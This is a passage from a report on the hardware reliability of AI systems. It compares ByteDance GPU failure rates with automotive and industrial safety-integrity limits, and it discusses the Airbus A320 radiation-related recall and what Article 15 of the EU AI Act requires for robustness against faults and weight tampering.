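Texas Instruments (2020), which makes chips for cars, distinguishes between two kinds of fault. Systematic faults come from mistakes in design, development or manufacturing, and a better process can prevent them. Random hardware faults occur because all electronics eventually fail, so engineers can only try to detect them and limit their effects.

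Two standards set numerical limits for dangerous random failures. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general and has safety integrity levels from SIL 1 to SIL 4. ISO 26262 covers cars and has levels from ASIL A to the strictest, ASIL D. Engineers often express the limits in FIT ("failures in time"), where one FIT is one failure in a billion hours (In Compliance Magazine). The table combines Rausand's figures for IEC 61508, which apply to systems in continuous or frequent use, with Texas Instruments' figures for ISO 26262.

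| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | FIT |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 1 to 10 |
| ASIL B and C | at most 10⁻⁷ | 100 |
| ASIL D | at most 10⁻⁸ | 10 |

The car limits are averages over a system's operational lifetime, according to *Calculating Probability Metric for Random Hardware Failures (PMHF) in the New Version* (2018). They are not absolute, since the standard describes its table of limits as a "possible source for derivation" of a target, in wording reproduced by the chip maker Infineon. Even at the strictest limit, ASIL D, a system would fail dangerously about three times a year across a fleet of a million cars that each drive for 300 hours a year.

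#### Applying the numbers to GPUs

ByteDance's rate of one incident per 81,000 GPU-days is one per 1.94 million GPU-hours, or about 514 failures per billion hours (FIT) for each GPU. That is roughly 50 times the limit for ASIL D. A model that runs on eight such GPUs would have a rate of about 4,100 FIT.

This comparison is rough. The standards count failures that could cause danger, while many wrong results in a language model are harmless. But ByteDance's count is a minimum and covers only training incidents. The comparison still suggests that an ordinary data-centre GPU without further protection would be a poor choice for a system that must meet the strictest car standard.

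Checks can reduce the rate of dangerous failures that go undetected. Engineers call the share of dangerous failures that the checks detect the diagnostic coverage:

diagnostic coverage = rate of detected dangerous failures ÷ rate of all dangerous failures.

The checks would need to catch about 98% of errors to reduce 514 FIT to 10. ByteDance's SDCHunter caught 91% of the artificial errors in its training tests, and the same rate here would leave about 46 FIT. The checks must also detect errors quickly enough to prevent harm. A check run the next day, for example, would be too late for a model that controls a machine.

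IEC 61508 also allows designers to claim a higher SIL for redundant systems. According to Rausand, if 60 to 90% of the failures in a complex device are either safe or detected, the designer may claim at most SIL 1 for a single device, SIL 2 if the system can tolerate one device failing, and SIL 3 if it can tolerate two.

Chip designers already apply these targets to neural-network hardware. *Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator* (2024) examined a small chip for running neural networks in embedded devices. Arm designed it to meet ASIL B and C. The study found that the chip did not meet ASIL D, but that it would if some parts were duplicated and the storage elements in others were strengthened. These changes would make the chip larger.

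#### What a budget leaves out

Setting a failure budget requires first defining a dangerous failure. This is fairly clear for a brake, but a language model can fail dangerously by giving one wrong drug dose in an otherwise excellent answer, so the operator would have to define dangerous failure separately for each use. Many language model services can reach a safe state by stopping when a check fails, which is harder for a car on a motorway or an aircraft in flight.

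It is also unclear whether the limits would count failures from all defective chips. Both standards exclude systematic faults from their figures for random failures. Mitra and colleagues attribute Google's silent corruption to manufacturing defects. Under Texas Instruments' definition, these would be systematic if they resulted from an inadequate process, while the cumulative wear that Zheng and colleagues suspect at ByteDance would be random. An operator who left out manufacturing defects could report meeting the limits while defective GPUs continued to produce wrong results.

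These budgets cannot account for Rowhammer attacks, because an attacker can wait for a favourable moment and repeat whatever works, so a failure rate measured before the attack would not apply during it. The engineering approach is therefore most useful for accidents, where an operator can measure rates and add checks, but defending against attacks also requires ordinary computer security.

### The Airbus A320 recall

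Aviation recently showed how an industry can react when corrupted data may have affected a safety-critical computer. A JetBlue A320 pitched downward without a pilot command and lost 100 feet of altitude. FlightGlobal's *JetBlue A320 lost 100ft altitude in upset that preceded software grounding* reports that, according to US investigators, 22 people were injured. The autopilot stayed on and the rest of the flight was uneventful.

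On 28 November 2025, Airbus (2025) said its analysis of the event had shown that intense solar radiation "may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". It asked airlines to take immediate precautions. The precautions affected about 6,000 aircraft, according to Fortune's *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (2025).

The suspected part was the elevator aileron computer, which helps control the aircraft's movement. According to a working paper for ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, Airbus had found a weakness in the computer's combination of software and hardware. Radiation could cause a single event upset, in which a particle changes data in a chip. EASA (2026), the European aviation regulator, says that in the worst case the elevator could move without a command and put more load on the aircraft than its structure can bear.

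EASA issued an emergency directive on the day of the announcement, banning one version of the computer, L104, and requiring airlines to use L103+ instead. For newer aircraft this mostly meant undoing a recent software update, which took a few hours at most, according to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue*. Older aircraft needed new hardware. The US regulator, the FAA, issued a matching order, *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026).

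EASA calls the computer's malfunction only a "possible contributing factor" in the JetBlue event, and the documents do not prove that a particle caused the event. The authorities still acted because the weakness was plausible and the possible consequences were severe.

A software change could determine whether a computer is acceptable or banned. Changing a model's number format can have a similar effect, because the format determines how much a bit flip can change a weight. Operators who test how well a model tolerates faults should repeat those tests after changing the format or the software that runs the model.

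The aviation response also depended on knowing which version of the computer each aircraft carried. An AI operator who discovers a defective type of GPU would need similar records to find the affected copies of a model and their outputs.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets rules for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or as safety components of products. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027. Article 15 applies to a general chatbot only if it is part of a high-risk system.

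*Article 15*, as given on the European Commission's page, requires such systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. A system that behaves well in tests but fails on worn hardware does not meet this requirement, so the article comes close to making step 2 of the assurance argument a legal duty. The provider must also declare the system's accuracy in its instructions for use.

Paragraph 4 covers accidents and requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" that may occur in the system or its environment. Its general wording seems to include bit flips and defective chips, though it mentions neither. It lists redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans, as one possible solution. Recital 75, an explanatory passage reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 75*, adds mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation.

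Paragraph 5 requires systems to resist attempts by unauthorised people to alter their outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. A Rowhammer attack on a model's weights fits this description. The paragraph's list of attacks specific to AI includes manipulated training data, manipulated pre-trained components and inputs designed to cause mistakes, but not changes to the weights in memory after deployment. A provider who worked only through that list could miss those changes.

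Unlike the car and industrial standards, Article 15 sets no maximum failure rate. It requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, and the measures it requires depend on the circumstances. Whether a provider must switch on ECC, recheck the weights every minute or compare results between GPUs will therefore depend on later standards and on how authorities interpret the law.

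Developers can make their assurances easier to assess without waiting for those standards. When they report a model's test results, they could state whether outsiders can run programs on the same GPUs as the model, whether ECC is on, and how soon the operator would notice a changed weight. To assess claims about very rare failures, readers would also need to know how often the operator finds defective GPUs and how long those GPUs had been running the model for users.
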